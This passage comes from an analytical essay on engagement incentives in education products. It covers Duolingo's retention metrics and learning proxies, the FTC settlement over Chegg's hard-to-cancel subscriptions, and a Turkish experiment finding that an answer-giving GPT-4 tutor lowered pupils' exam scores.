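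| New users' return rate up 2%, to 40.8% | 2,040 | 3,040 |
| Regular users' return rate up 2%, to 81.6% | 2,174 | 3,174 |

Regular users have the same chance of leaving each day, so an increase in their return rate (CURR) helps every day. The test slightly overstates CURR's advantage, because a 2% increase in a large rate is more percentage points than a 2% increase in a small one. But if both return rates rise by one percentage point, the increase for regular users still adds 105 people, compared with 50 for newcomers.

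The company set up a team to raise CURR and judged its work with A/B tests, which compare users given a changed version of the app with users given the old one. Over four years CURR rose by 21%, which Mazal says cut the daily loss of the best users by more than 40%. A rise from 66% to 80% would fit both figures. Daily users grew 4.5-fold over the same years, but the company was also expanding abroad, adding social features and going viral on TikTok, so higher retention can't explain all of the growth.

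The seven states depend only on when someone last used the app. A woman who learns enough Italian for her new job and stops is counted as dormant a month later, and so is a man who gave up after three lessons. In the algebra example, it mattered a great deal whether departing customers had finished or quit, but a team that works from these states can't tell which they did and will try to keep both.

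### Leagues, streaks and quests

The team's first success was a system of leagues, adapted from the game FarmVille 2. Mazal had worked on that game and believed that people compete harder against strangers who play about as much as they do than against friends who have lost interest. Duolingo enrolled all learners automatically. They earn experience points (XP) for lessons, compete on a weekly leaderboard and move up to tougher leagues if they do well.

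Learning time rose by 17%, and the number of people who spent at least an hour a day on the app, five days a week, tripled. Mazal presents this as a triumph, but Duolingo was less enthusiastic about such gains in a later post about how it measures learning. It found that changes to leaderboards raised total learning time mostly among a small group of very active learners who "were already doing more than enough", so much of the 17% increase may have come from the people who least needed to study more.

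A streak is the number of days in a row on which someone has done anything in the app. A member of the team noticed that people who reached a ten-day streak were much less likely to leave. Mazal admits that much of this was selection, since keen people are more likely to reach ten days, but the company tried improving the feature anyway. A late-night warning to people about to lose their streak produced the first big gain in retention. Further gains came from animations, calendars, rewards and changes to the "streak freeze", which protects a streak when someone misses a day.

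Mazal explains that a streak works because each day added to it makes people care more about returning. That closely resembles the habit in Ichihashi and Kim's model, which makes users worse off, but a streak need not do the same to a language learner. Many of the New England gym members might have been grateful for something that got them to go. Whether a streak is helpful or oppressive depends on whether the learner still wants to practise on day 400, which can't be determined from retention figures.

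In June 2026 Duolingo let people restore their longest-ever streak by completing three lessons. Its *Shareholder letter Q2 2026* (2026) reports that 15.4 million people did so, nearly 8 million of whom had no active streak at the time. According to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Duolingo Inc Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told investors that they were staying longer than returning users usually do. Even someone who hadn't used the app at all in 2025 could restore a streak, though a streak is supposed to count consecutive days of practice. People evidently value the number itself, apart from the practice it is meant to record.

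Quests are small daily tasks, such as finishing five lessons or scoring 80% in four of them. The easiest comes first to get people started, and later ones push them towards new material.

### Choosing the reminder

The app also sends notifications reminding people to practise, and Mazal says Duolingo was careful not to send too many. The head of Groupon, a discount company, had told von Ahn that his staff kept testing additional daily emails. Each test raised their numbers, until customers began ignoring the emails altogether. Duolingo therefore let its staff freely change the timing, wording and pictures of notifications, but they needed a strong justification and the chief executive's approval to send more of them.

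Within that limit, a bandit algorithm chooses which reminder each person gets. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* (2020) explains the method for general readers. Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines. A gambler in a room of unfamiliar machines would try many of them, track what each pays, and gradually move to the best ones. Duolingo's algorithm does the same with pre-written messages, counting a message as successful when the recipient completes a lesson. In the data set published by Duolingo Research, the recipient must do so within two hours.

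The standard method needed two changes. The first was for messages that suit only some people, such as one that mentions a streak. People with long streaks tend to practise whatever message they receive, so a message written for them looks more effective than it is. Suppose 60% of them do a lesson after the streak message and 59% after other messages, while 12% of beginners do a lesson after a message written for beginners and 8% after other messages. The beginners' message is more useful despite its lower success rate. Duolingo therefore compares each message only with others sent to the same type of learner.

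The second change accounts for novelty. An ordinary bandit algorithm finds the best option and repeats it, but the company's analysis of about 200 million reminders confirmed that fresh messages persuade people better than familiar ones. So the algorithm lowers the score of a message that a person has seen recently, and the penalty fades with time. The engineers based this fading on the same forgetting curve the app uses to estimate how well people remember words.

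Within weeks of the launch, more learners were completing lessons more often, and the company credits the algorithm with bringing back tens of thousands of new learners. The algorithm's reward is based on finished lessons, which is better than rewarding taps on the screen. But every finished lesson counts the same, so the reward doesn't favour a message that leads to a hard lesson over one that leads to an easy one.

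### Measuring learning by the minute

Duolingo has a research group that studies how much its users learn. These studies are too slow for testing small, frequent changes to the app, such as a redesigned button, so the company also wanted a proxy metric for learning. Duolingo describes three attempts at one, with the second and third each fixing a fault in the one before.

The first measure was total sessions, the number of lessons and other activities that people completed. Harder lessons take longer, so a learner who spent 15 minutes repeating easy material might complete five sessions and score higher than one who completed three hard sessions in the same time.

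Staff next counted time spent learning. A few very studious people dominated the total, so the company instead tried to raise the share of learners who spent at least 15 minutes a day. This threshold has an advantage over a total because nobody at the company gains by moving a person from one hour a day to two. But it still counted all minutes equally, whether a learner was learning the past tense for the first time or playing a matching game with words she already knew.

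The third measure, "time spent learning well", counts time on the course's main path in full and time on other activities at half. The main path includes new lessons, stories, personalised practice and unit reviews. The other activities include timed games and additional practice.

| Minutes on the path | Other minutes | Total minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
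| 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 |

The second learner needs ten more minutes to match the first, so the formula gives the company a reason to move people onto the path. But 30 minutes of timed games counts for as much as 15 minutes of new lessons, even if the player makes no progress through the course.

More fundamentally, the formula still measures time. Suppose the company's teachers find a way to teach in 10 minutes what used to take 15. If learners use the saved five minutes to go further, they learn more and the score stays the same. But if they close the app, the score falls by a third, even though they have learned just as much as before. The better lesson would then lose an A/B test judged on this measure. The slower algebra tutor had the same advantage over the faster one.

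The published experiments show what the company can achieve by using the measure. The points system had been drawing people away from lessons on the path, so the company raised the rewards for those lessons. A partial adjustment added about 1.1 million minutes a day, and the full one added about 1.8 million. That is only about five seconds each across 20 million people, but the company achieved it just by changing how many points people earned.

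In another test, staff shortened the lessons, hoping people would do more of them. People didn't do enough extra lessons to make up for the shorter length, and the score fell. Adding new content to the path always raised the score. Duolingo hypothesises that people enjoy fresh material, which may well be right. But such a test can't distinguish a longer course that teaches more from one that has been padded, and AI has made courses cheap to lengthen. The company published 20,500 course units in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 7,100 a quarter in 2025, according to Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q1 2026* (2026). Some of this was plainly useful, since the courses in its nine most popular languages now reach the level at which, the company says, someone can hold a professional job in the language.

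### What users learn

Duolingo justifies giving path lessons more weight by citing an independent study by researchers at Northern Arizona University and East Carolina University, which found that the number of lessons a learner completed was the strongest predictor of learning gains. This is encouraging because it connects something the company counts with something learners want. But keener learners may both complete more lessons and learn more, as with the GCSE pupils who answered more questions. The study also compared users with one another, so it doesn't show whether they would have learned more from the same hours with a teacher or a textbook.

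The study also supports Duolingo's formula less than it might seem to, because the study predicts learning gains from lessons completed, whereas the formula counts minutes. Two learners who finish the same 100 lessons have the same predicted gain, but the formula gives the slower one a higher score.

Duolingo's own account shows that some learners chased points at the expense of learning. Monthly challenges used to depend on XP, and some learners spent the last days of the month "gaming the system" to earn it in bulk. Others collected points on easy material to climb the leaderboards. Duolingo responded by basing the challenges on quests and awarding more XP for path lessons. It doesn't report how many learners did this or how much it harmed their learning. The rebalancing experiment does suggest that many learners choose activities that earn more points, which caused the problem but also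 made it possible to fix.

None of this shows dependence, because people can waste time on easy games without losing any skill. Compulsive use is more plausible for a few of the users with very long streaks or a place in a top league, but counting their days and hours can't show whether their use is compulsive. Someone would have to ask them whether they had tried to cut down.

A newer feature comes closer to measuring what people have learned. Duolingo told shareholders that, since early 2026, learners have had to pass a check at the end of each unit before they can continue. The results can also help the company find units that teach badly. But the check comes straight after the lessons and uses the same format, so passing it is weaker evidence of learning than following a conversation in the language three months later. The company could also lose some users, because people who fail may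 leave.

### The turn towards users in 2026

In February 2026 von Ahn told shareholders that the company would put better teaching and user growth ahead of revenue. Daily users had grown by at least 40% a year from the second quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. Growth then slowed to 30% by the end of 2025, and the company expected about 20% for 2026. Duolingo partly blamed itself for the slowdown. It had raised its income per user mainly by adding small amounts of friction for people who don't pay, such as more advertisements and prompts to subscribe, and it now believed this had put people off.

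Duolingo estimated that removing friction would cost it more than $50 million in customer payments in 2026. Combined with its other changes, it expected this to leave growth in those payments at about 11% instead of nearly 20%, a difference of roughly $100 million. In return, it hoped to reach 100 million daily users in 2028. TribLive (2026) reported that investors were alarmed.

For the figures since then, the first row comes from Duolingo (2025), the last from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), and the rest from the company's quarterly letters.

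| Quarter | Daily users | Growth in daily users over a year | Growth in revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | over 50 million | 36% | 41% |
| Q4 2025 | 52.7 million | 30% | 35% |
| Q1 2026 | 56.5 million | 21% | 27% |
| Q2 2026 | 58.7 million | 23% | 18% |
| Q3 2026 | 64.9 million | 29% | 14% |

Duolingo gained the users it wanted, and its revenue growth slowed, as it had warned. Its shares still fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading in August when it forecast lower revenue than analysts expected (Sriram, 2026, *Duolingo's soft quarterly revenue outlook overshadows stronger user growth forecast*). A public company that gives up income for its free users evidently has to keep defending that decision.

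Von Ahn said in November that most of the growth came from small changes to the app. Sanders (2026) reports in *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that the company now runs hundreds of A/B tests a week, and that the number of tests per month had risen by about 90% in a year while staff grew by 10%. CURR had reached a record 84% by the second quarter, about one point higher than a year earlier. At 84%, the average unbroken run of daily use is 6.25 days, compared with 5.9 days at 83%.

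Duolingo will also pay staff a company-wide bonus if daily users in the last quarter of 2026 are at least 25% higher than a year earlier, or about 65.9 million. In August the company estimated that the bonus would cost around $10 million, and by November it had set aside $11.4 million. The only condition management described to investors is the number of users, which gives product managers a financial reason to choose a change that improves retention over one that improves learning.

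Cost and revenue together determine who can learn from Duolingo's most promising teaching feature, Video Call, in which learners talk with an AI character. The company says, based on its own research, that the calls improve speaking, and the average number of words users speak in them more than doubled in a year. Each call initially cost Duolingo about $0.30, or $9 a month for a learner who made one every day, so it offered calls only in Max, its most expensive subscription. It then cut the cost to well under a cent per call by switching mainly to AI models that anyone can download and run. Duolingo is now closing Max and moving calls to the cheaper Super tier, where they can reach about ten times as many people.

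Free users still don't get video calls. Dolphin Research's *DUOL (Trans)* (2026), a paraphrase of the August investor call, gives two reasons: the cost, and the fact that Video Call persuades many people to subscribe. The cost is real. If all 64.9 million daily users made one video call a day at a full cent each, the bill would be nearly $240 million a year, about a fifth of expected revenue. But even if the calls cost nothing, Duolingo would still have a reason to reserve them for subscribers, because the better a feature teaches, the more people will pay for it and the more the company loses by giving it away.

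Von Ahn has promised that the company will not add friction for free users. It is instead looking for revenue in longer free trials, better advertisements and in-app purchases, and in August it was testing a half-price subscription with advertisements. Some existing friction remains, since free users have a limited allowance of "energy" except during a trial. A business that wanted only to maximise time in the app would be unlikely to limit practice, so here the subscription model restrains use.

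### "They can't learn if they churn"

Duolingo sums up its defence as "they can't learn if they churn". The company thinks that when a learner has time only for a quick game that maintains their streak, playing it is better than missing a day.

There are good arguments for this. Learning a language takes hundreds of hours, most of them unexciting, and people learn very little from even a superb course if they abandon it in the second week. Most of the app's users pay nothing, and for many of them the alternative to a lesson is probably scrolling through social media, as management argued in August, rather than an evening class. A language also takes so long to learn that few users finish, so the company loses much less by teaching well than the algebra tutor did. Duolingo also changed its points and measures when they encouraged people to repeat easy material, and it published its reasons.

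The slogan is true, but it covers only half of what determines learning. The total that users learn is the number who stay multiplied by how much each of them learns on average. A change that keeps 60 people out of 100 instead of 50 is worth making as long as the average falls by less than a sixth. If it falls by more, the company has more users but they learn less in total. Duolingo's A/B tests measure retention precisely and overnight, but they measure learning only through minutes spent in the app.

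The daily figures also don't measure how long people practise. A lesson takes about two minutes, so someone who does one every day for a year practises for about 12 hours. Someone who meets the company's standard of 15 minutes a day practises for 91. Both have a 365-day streak and count the same towards daily users, CURR and the staff bonus.

Duolingo's experience with friction is the best reason to worry about learning, which the company doesn't measure directly. For years it increased its income by adding small annoyances, and only later concluded that together they had slowed its growth. Damage to learning could build up in the same way and would be harder to notice, because people who learn less than they might have don't necessarily leave. The company already shows different versions of the app to different people, so it could check for this damage by leaving a random group without streaks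 or leagues for six months and then giving everyone a language test outside the app.

The evidence so far shows that Duolingo optimises for use, that it has made serious efforts to steer that use towards learning, and that people who complete more lessons learn more. It does not show that the app leaves anyone worse off. In August management said it was testing shorter sessions because people's attention spans are shrinking, and that it hoped learners would return several times a day. When the company last shortened its lessons, its score for "time spent learning well" fell. If the new version raises retention but lowers that score again, the company will have to decide which measure to follow.

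## Chegg: homework answers by subscription

Chegg is an American company that started out renting textbooks and then built a bigger business selling homework help to high school and college students. Students who lose interest have to cancel or the monthly charges continue, whereas most Duolingo users pay nothing and can leave by no longer opening the app. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Chegg of making subscriptions too hard to cancel. By then Chegg was already losing customers to free chatbots.

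### What students pay for

Chegg Study, the main product, offers worked solutions to problems from students' textbooks. Students can also send in other questions. Subject experts answer these, and since 2023 AI systems have too. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes a customer who was charged $16.95 a month.

Chegg can sell the same worked solution to every student assigned that problem, at almost no extra cost. In 2024 it had 71 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying to deliver its services, according to its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2026). Each additional month a subscriber stayed was therefore worth a lot to the company.

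Homework also creates a recurring need for help. The algebra student cancels her tutor once she can solve equations, but a Chegg subscriber who gets through calculus may have physics next term. Chegg tells investors that its customers turn over quickly mainly because they graduate. A student who learns to do her problem sets alone has less reason to keep paying until she graduates.

Many subscriptions probably end well before graduation. Screenshots in the FTC's complaint show that Mathway, an equation solver Chegg owns, cost about $10 a month or $40 a year. Offering a year for the price of four months suggests that Chegg expected many monthly subscribers to leave within a few months. If a student would otherwise pay for four months, one unwanted month raises Chegg's revenue from her by a quarter.

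### How students cancelled

To cancel Chegg Study on the website, a student had to sign in and open her account page, which didn't mention cancellation. She then had to click through to her orders and find a small "Cancel subscription" link near more prominent orange buttons that did other things. Until about September 2024, that link led to four more pages.

| Page | What it showed | Orange button | How to continue cancelling |
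|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon | A discount for one month | "Keep subscription" | A less prominent link |
| Pause | An offer to pause for up to three months | "Pause subscription" | A blue link |
| Survey | A compulsory question about why she was leaving | "Continue" | The orange button, after giving a reason |
| Perks | The tools and benefits she would lose | "Cancel subscription" | The orange button |

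The orange button stopped the cancellation on the first two pages and continued it on the last two. Canceling was harder in a phone's web browser, where the cancellation link didn't appear until about January 2023 and where, until July 2024, students had to scroll down to see the final button.

Chegg's other products also had obstacles to cancelling. Subscribers to BibMe, a citation tool, had to go to Chegg's main site to cancel and often had to sign in again. Mathway showed two buttons in a row labelled "Confirm Cancellation", and only the second one worked.

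Some of these pages could help a student. For example, someone with no classes over the summer might want to pause the subscription. But one customer saw only part of the page on a phone, closed it thinking the subscription was over, and found another charge a month later. The sequence as a whole fits the definition of a dark pattern because it steered people into keeping a subscription they had decided to end.

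The FTC said that since October 2020 Chegg had charged nearly 200,000 people after they asked to cancel, either on the website or through customer service. To get their money back they had to contact customer service, and in many cases Chegg refused a refund or gave only a partial one. The FTC didn't separate people who misunderstood the cancellation pages from people whose completed cancellations Chegg failed to process.

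### Retention as a target

Chegg's managers knew for years that customers had trouble cancelling, according to internal messages quoted by the FTC. In January 2021 an executive who later became CEO asked why cancellation was the main reason that Chegg Study customers contacted support. His staff replied that the cancellation option might be buried too deep in the account pages. Management considered making the link more visible but didn't.

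That May, the same executive told staff to make the survey compulsory. He wrote that there "should be some pain involved" in cancelling, and that a few questions were not much to ask. In November 2022, he listed the retention rate among the company's goals and made one employee accountable for it. A few months later, a director proposed adding a coupon and a reminder of the product's features to the cancellation pages, as quick ways to reduce cancellations.

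These changes made retention a worse measure of whether customers wanted to stay, because it also counted people who had tried to leave and failed. In January 2024 a vice president told other managers that some customers whom Chegg appeared to have persuaded to stay were just confused by the pages. Another vice president reported that month that 8% to 10% of customers who cancelled contacted customer service, and that they accounted for more than a third of all customer service contacts.

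A subscription company can count someone as retained even if they haven't opened the product in months. Duolingo's retention figures are harder to distort in this way because they count only people who come back and do something in the app.

### The settlement

The FTC sued Chegg under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law that covers online subscriptions and other sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges. Sellers must clearly disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC accused Chegg of violating only the last requirement.

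Chegg agreed to pay $7.5 million, which the FTC will use for refunds. *FTC, Chegg Stipulate To $7.5M Judgment In ROSCA Dispute Over Cancellation Policies* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the agreed order permanently requires the company to provide a simple way to cancel. The order also permanently bars Chegg from misrepresenting the cancellation process. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, cancelling must be at least as easy as signing up, and charges must stop immediately.

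Chegg settled the case. On the day the FTC filed its complaint, Chegg and the FTC also filed the *Joint Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025), asking the judge to approve an order that would resolve everything in dispute. The allegations therefore never went to trial.

The $7.5 million payment would come to $37.50 each if divided equally among 200,000 people, or a little over two months of a $16.95 monthly subscription. Some customers complained that Chegg had charged them for longer than that. The payment was less than five days of Chegg's 2024 revenue. The duty to keep cancellation simple may matter more, because it is permanent and limits what Chegg can earn from students who are trying to leave.

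The FTC's "Click-to-Cancel" rule would have set more detailed requirements for all subscription companies, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds shortly before the settlement, as the law firm Fisher Phillips notes. The agency can still bring cases under ROSCA, but in each one it has to argue that the company's cancellation process isn't "simple".

In 2020, before the Chegg case, the FTC reached a $10 million settlement in a similar case against Age of Learning, which runs ABCmouse, a subscription learning app for young children. The FTC alleged that the company advertised easy cancellation but made it difficult, and that it failed to tell parents clearly that memberships would renew automatically. Parents pay for ABCmouse but children use it, so a child can lose interest long before a parent notices the next charge.

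### Keeping a payer is not the same as keeping a learner

The Chegg case shows that the company kept charging people who no longer wanted its service. It doesn't show that Chegg made students dependent on its answers. Many of the complaints suggest the opposite, since they came from students who had decided they could do without Chegg. Some had already stopped using it, including one customer who objected to monthly charges for "something I'm no longer using".

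These customers had trouble stopping their payments rather than their use of Chegg, so they were not compulsive users either. They were more like the gym members who had stopped going but had not yet cancelled, though many of Chegg's customers had tried to cancel, while the gym members had mostly put it off.

Finding dependence would require tracking how well students who still used Chegg performed without help. The FTC had no reason to do this, because ROSCA applies to subscriptions in the same way regardless of the product. In an experiment at a Turkish high school, researchers had already tested how ready answers affect learning.

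The two problems also need different remedies. An easy cancellation page helps a student who wants to leave, but not one who is content to copy answers every week. A tutor that withholds answers could still be hard to cancel. But making cancellation hard weakens the company's incentive to teach, because it loses less money when students find the product useless.

### What free chatbots did to Chegg

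In April 2023 Chegg announced that it would use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in its service. It began introducing a new AI-based version that September. Chegg acknowledges that the new version attracted fewer new students than it had expected. Students could already get similar help from ChatGPT, often for free.

Google then started keeping many of the remaining students from reaching Chegg's site. Chegg had relied on students finding its pages when they searched the web for a homework question. In August 2024 Google greatly expanded AI Overviews, which put an AI-written answer above the search results. Chegg sued Google under antitrust law in February 2025.

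Chegg had 2.6 million subscribers in the second quarter of 2025, 40% fewer than a year earlier (Chegg, 2025). Its subscription revenue fell by 39%, so the average subscriber was paying about as much as before. The company cut about 640 jobs that year, more than half of its workforce.

In the figures below, academic services include Chegg Study and Chegg's other homework, writing and math tools. The quarterly figures come from EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026), and the annual figures come from the company's report.

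| Period | Academic services revenue | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $543.6 million | $617.6 million |
| 2025 | $308.3 million | $376.9 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $60.2 million | $77.7 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $30.0 million | $46.5 million |

Despite this collapse, Chegg (2026) told investors in August that monthly retention at Chegg Study was still "very strong". Retention can hold steady while a business shrinks if fewer people sign up. Suppose 100 students sign up each month and 10% of subscribers leave each month, which keeps the total at 1,000. If sign-ups fall to 50 a month, the total drops to about 640 after a year and eventually to 500, even though the same 10% leave each month.

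Retention can improve while a company shrinks. If new subscribers are the most likely to cancel, a company with fewer of them will have a lower average cancellation rate. Some remaining subscribers may find Chegg better than a chatbot, and others may have forgotten that they are paying. Confusion about how to cancel is a less likely explanation than it would have been in 2023, because Chegg had removed several of its cancellation pages by then.

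Chegg no longer expects homework help to make it grow. Chegg (2026) described workforce training and language courses as its "growth engine" in February 2026, with the older academic business supplying cash. By August it was also planning to help students find internships and jobs, including by filling in their applications. The training and language business has not grown much so far, and its revenue fell by 6% in the third quarter. Job search also has a drawback as a business, since a student who finds a job stops needing the service.

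Chegg now licenses learning content from its library of more than 100 million pieces to other organisations, which earned it $10.8 million in 2025. It warns investors that some of these organisations may use the content to train AI models that compete with its own products.

### Better teaching or cheaper answers

Chegg also competes with apps built to answer homework questions. Photomath, which Google owns, solves mathematics problems step by step from a student's photograph. Gauth, from TikTok's original parent company ByteDance, does much the same across more subjects. Brainly began as a site where students answered each other's questions and has since added AI. All three offer some help free and sell subscriptions for more, such as fuller explanations on Photomath or ad-free use of Brainly.

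Mathway divides its free and paid versions in a similar way. On its subscription page, it told people who were about to cancel that they would lose the step-by-step work and start seeing ads. Students who don't pay therefore get the answer without the explanation. Charging for explanations is a sensible way to make money when answers are available everywhere, but it leaves students who can't pay with the part that teaches them least.

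Competition has clearly made answers cheaper and faster, but there is much less evidence that it has improved teaching. Chegg tells investors that its losses come from free rivals, quicker responses and fewer visitors from Google. A student could switch for any of these reasons even if she learns no more from the new product than from the old one. Chegg's own AI version failed to win students back, but this doesn't prove that they have no interest in learning, because a free chatbot offered much the same thing.

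A student who wants to understand her homework is probably better off with a chatbot than with a printed solution, because the chatbot can answer follow-up questions at any hour for free. But the chatbot also makes copying easier, and a student who only wants to finish has no reason to choose a tutor that makes her work. Competition over features that users value can improve quality, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model, but many homework customers just want a finished assignment.

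Laws against selling completed assignments may also become less effective as prices fall. In 2022, the United Kingdom made it a crime to provide such a service commercially. According to Chegg's summary of the law, the offence covers services that someone has paid for, so a free chatbot that completes the same assignment may not be covered.

Teachers have some influence over which kind of product succeeds. If most of a grade comes from homework, a copied answer can earn as many marks as one the student worked out. If supervised exams count for more, students have a stronger reason to look for a tutor that prepares them to work alone, and companies have a better chance of selling one.

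## A Turkish high school: answers versus hints

The FTC's case against Chegg left open whether ready-made answers harm learning. An experiment at a Turkish high school tested this with a chatbot instead of a library of solutions. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand pupils an AI tutor that provided answers on request, one that provided hints, or no AI tutor, and then set them an exam without any help. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

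### How the experiment worked

The experiment ran in the autumn of 2023 in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher first gave an ordinary lesson, reviewing a topic and solving examples on the board. Pupils then worked through four or five practice problems. Finally, they put everything away and took an exam in which each question matched one of the practice problems.

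Only the practice period differed between classes. Pupils in the control classes had their textbooks and notes but no devices. Pupils in the other classes got laptops that opened directly to a chat window running either GPT Base or GPT Tutor. Staff made sure nobody visited other websites. Both tutors used GPT-4, the model that Chegg was building into its service that autumn.

The school assigns pupils to ordinary classes at random, and the researchers randomly chose which tutor, if any, each class would get. They left honours classes out of the main analysis, which covers 839 pupils. Graders from outside the school marked the papers. Both the practice and the exam counted towards final grades, so pupils had a reason to get the practice problems right by any means available.

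### One problem with each tutor

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces the hidden instructions that the researchers gave GPT-4 for one practice problem. The pupil has to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0.

Parallel lines have the same slope. Rearranging the given equation to *y* = (2/3)*x* + 5/3 shows that the slope is 2/3. A line with that slope through (−2, 3) satisfies *y* − 3 = (2/3)(*x* + 2), which simplifies to *y* = (2/3)*x* + 13/3.

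The researchers gave GPT Base only a few sentences of instructions, telling GPT-4 to tutor the student through solving the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully. A pupil who typed "what is the answer?" would still usually get a full solution. She could copy it and go on to the next problem without thinking about slopes.

Under instructions that filled most of a page, GPT Tutor was never to give the full solution. GPT-4 was to ask for the pupil's own work first, then offer only as much help as she needed to make progress. Teachers also supplied the correct solution and a list of likely mistakes. On a problem about parallel lines, for example, GPT Tutor was to ask a pupil who hadn't started what she knew about the slopes of such lines. If she read the slope straight off the equation as 2, it was to warn her that the equation wasn't in the right form yet. If she proposed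 2*x* − 3*y* + *c* = 0, it was to tell her that she was right so far and leave her to find *c*, which is 13.

The matching exam question asked for the line through (1, −2) that is *perpendicular* to −*x* + 2*y* = 4. The given line has a slope of 1/2, so the perpendicular has a slope of −2 and the answer is *y* = −2*x*. Remembering the practice answer would not help, but a pupil who had found a slope and fitted a line through a point half an hour earlier had already practised most of the steps.

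### Higher practice marks, lower exam marks

The table gives scores out of 100. Each tutor's figure is the control group's average plus that tutor's estimated effect, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades.

| | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Compared with control | | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score, without help | 32 | 27 | 32 |
| Compared with control | | 17% lower | about level |

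Both tutors raised practice marks, the worse one by almost half. But on the exam, the pupils who had practised with GPT Base did worse than those who had practised with a textbook. A school that judged the tutors by homework scores would have renewed its licence for either of them.

The size of the harm is less certain than its existence. The estimated drop is 5.4 points, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to 10. A simple comparison of averages, which the researchers registered in advance, gives a drop of 3.5 points, or about 11%.

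GPT Tutor avoided the harm but produced no measurable benefit on the exam. The margin of error allows for a gain of about two points at most, which is very little for a tool that more than doubled practice marks. Part of the reason may be that GPT Tutor told pupils whether an answer was right, so they could keep trying until it was, which they couldn't do in the exam.

Both AI tutors also narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but not in the exam. About 62% of the pupils also had a private tutor. GPT Base lowered exam scores by a similar amount for pupils with and without one, so paying for human help didn't obviously protect them.

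### What pupils typed

The chat records show that pupils used the two tutors differently. In the first session, 38% of opening messages to GPT Base just repeated the question and 29% asked for the answer. By the fourth session, 26% repeated the question and 36% asked for the answer. With GPT Tutor, the share of opening messages that repeated the question fell from 31% in the first session to 13% in the fourth. By then, the most common opening, at 24%, was an attempt at the answer.

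When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. The pupils might have done badly in the exam because wrong solutions had misled them, rather than because they had skipped the work by copying.

Bastani and colleagues tested this by looking at which problems GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Faulty reasoning by GPT-4 lowered practice marks but had no detectable further effect on the matching exam questions. If pupils had absorbed the faulty method, it should have lowered their marks on those questions too. Arithmetic slips lowered practice marks about as much as faulty reasoning did, although pupils following the working should have caught many of them. Both results suggest that pupils were copying the answers without reading the working.

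This evidence is weaker than the main result. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss on a problem that GPT-4 always solved correctly was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, so they have largely fixed the harm if wrong solutions caused it. But if students did worse because they copied answers, greater accuracy makes copying more rewarding.

### What pupils believed

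Pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam than the control group. Those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although they hadn't. Like the algebra student in the opening example, who could not tell in advance which tutor would teach her faster, these pupils could not tell how well their tutor had taught them, even after using it and sitting an exam.

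The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time pupils would give up to have AI help. Compared with the control group, pupils who had used GPT Base would give up about two minutes more, and those who had used GPT Tutor nearly four more. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore find that both products pleased users. Because the question was about help during an exam, the answers may reflect a wish for marks more than a wish to learn.

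### What the design does and doesn't settle

The experiment varied the form of help pupils received, and it shows that a product that gives answers on request can leave them worse off, which is the fourth of the claims set out earlier. It did not test whether companies have a reason to sell such a product, since pupils paid nothing, no company gained from their use, and nobody chose either design because it sold better.

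The study offers limited evidence about the third claim, that designs which raise use differ from designs which teach. Pupils spent about 15.5 minutes a session with GPT Base and two minutes longer with GPT Tutor, and they sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem. So a company trying to maximise minutes would have picked GPT Tutor, the safer design. But these pupils could not switch to another chatbot. At home, a pupil who wants an answer and gets a question back can open a different one.

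Unlike the other tutor, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had correct solutions and teachers' notes on common errors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hints from the effect of accuracy. Better versions of GPT Tutor may be possible. "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering," the co-author Alp Sungu told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The tutor's instructions for the problem about parallel lines even describe the pupil as studying conditional propositions, an unrelated topic in logic.

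The exam also came straight after the practice. Pupils with GPT Base kept asking for answers through all four sessions and did worse without it, which resembles dependence. But the study did not follow them long enough to show whether they fell further behind or recovered once they revised for a final exam. It covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were still new.

### Unlimited access without harm

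Later experiments found that students can have an AI tutor open the whole time and still learn more. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, predicted that students would turn to the AI too early and that making them wait would help. They gave 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. Everyone then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the AI.

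The prediction was wrong. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text, enough to lift an average student to about the 63rd percentile. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 higher than the text-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between the two AI groups was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.066), so the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a delay helps, but much less reason to think it hurts.

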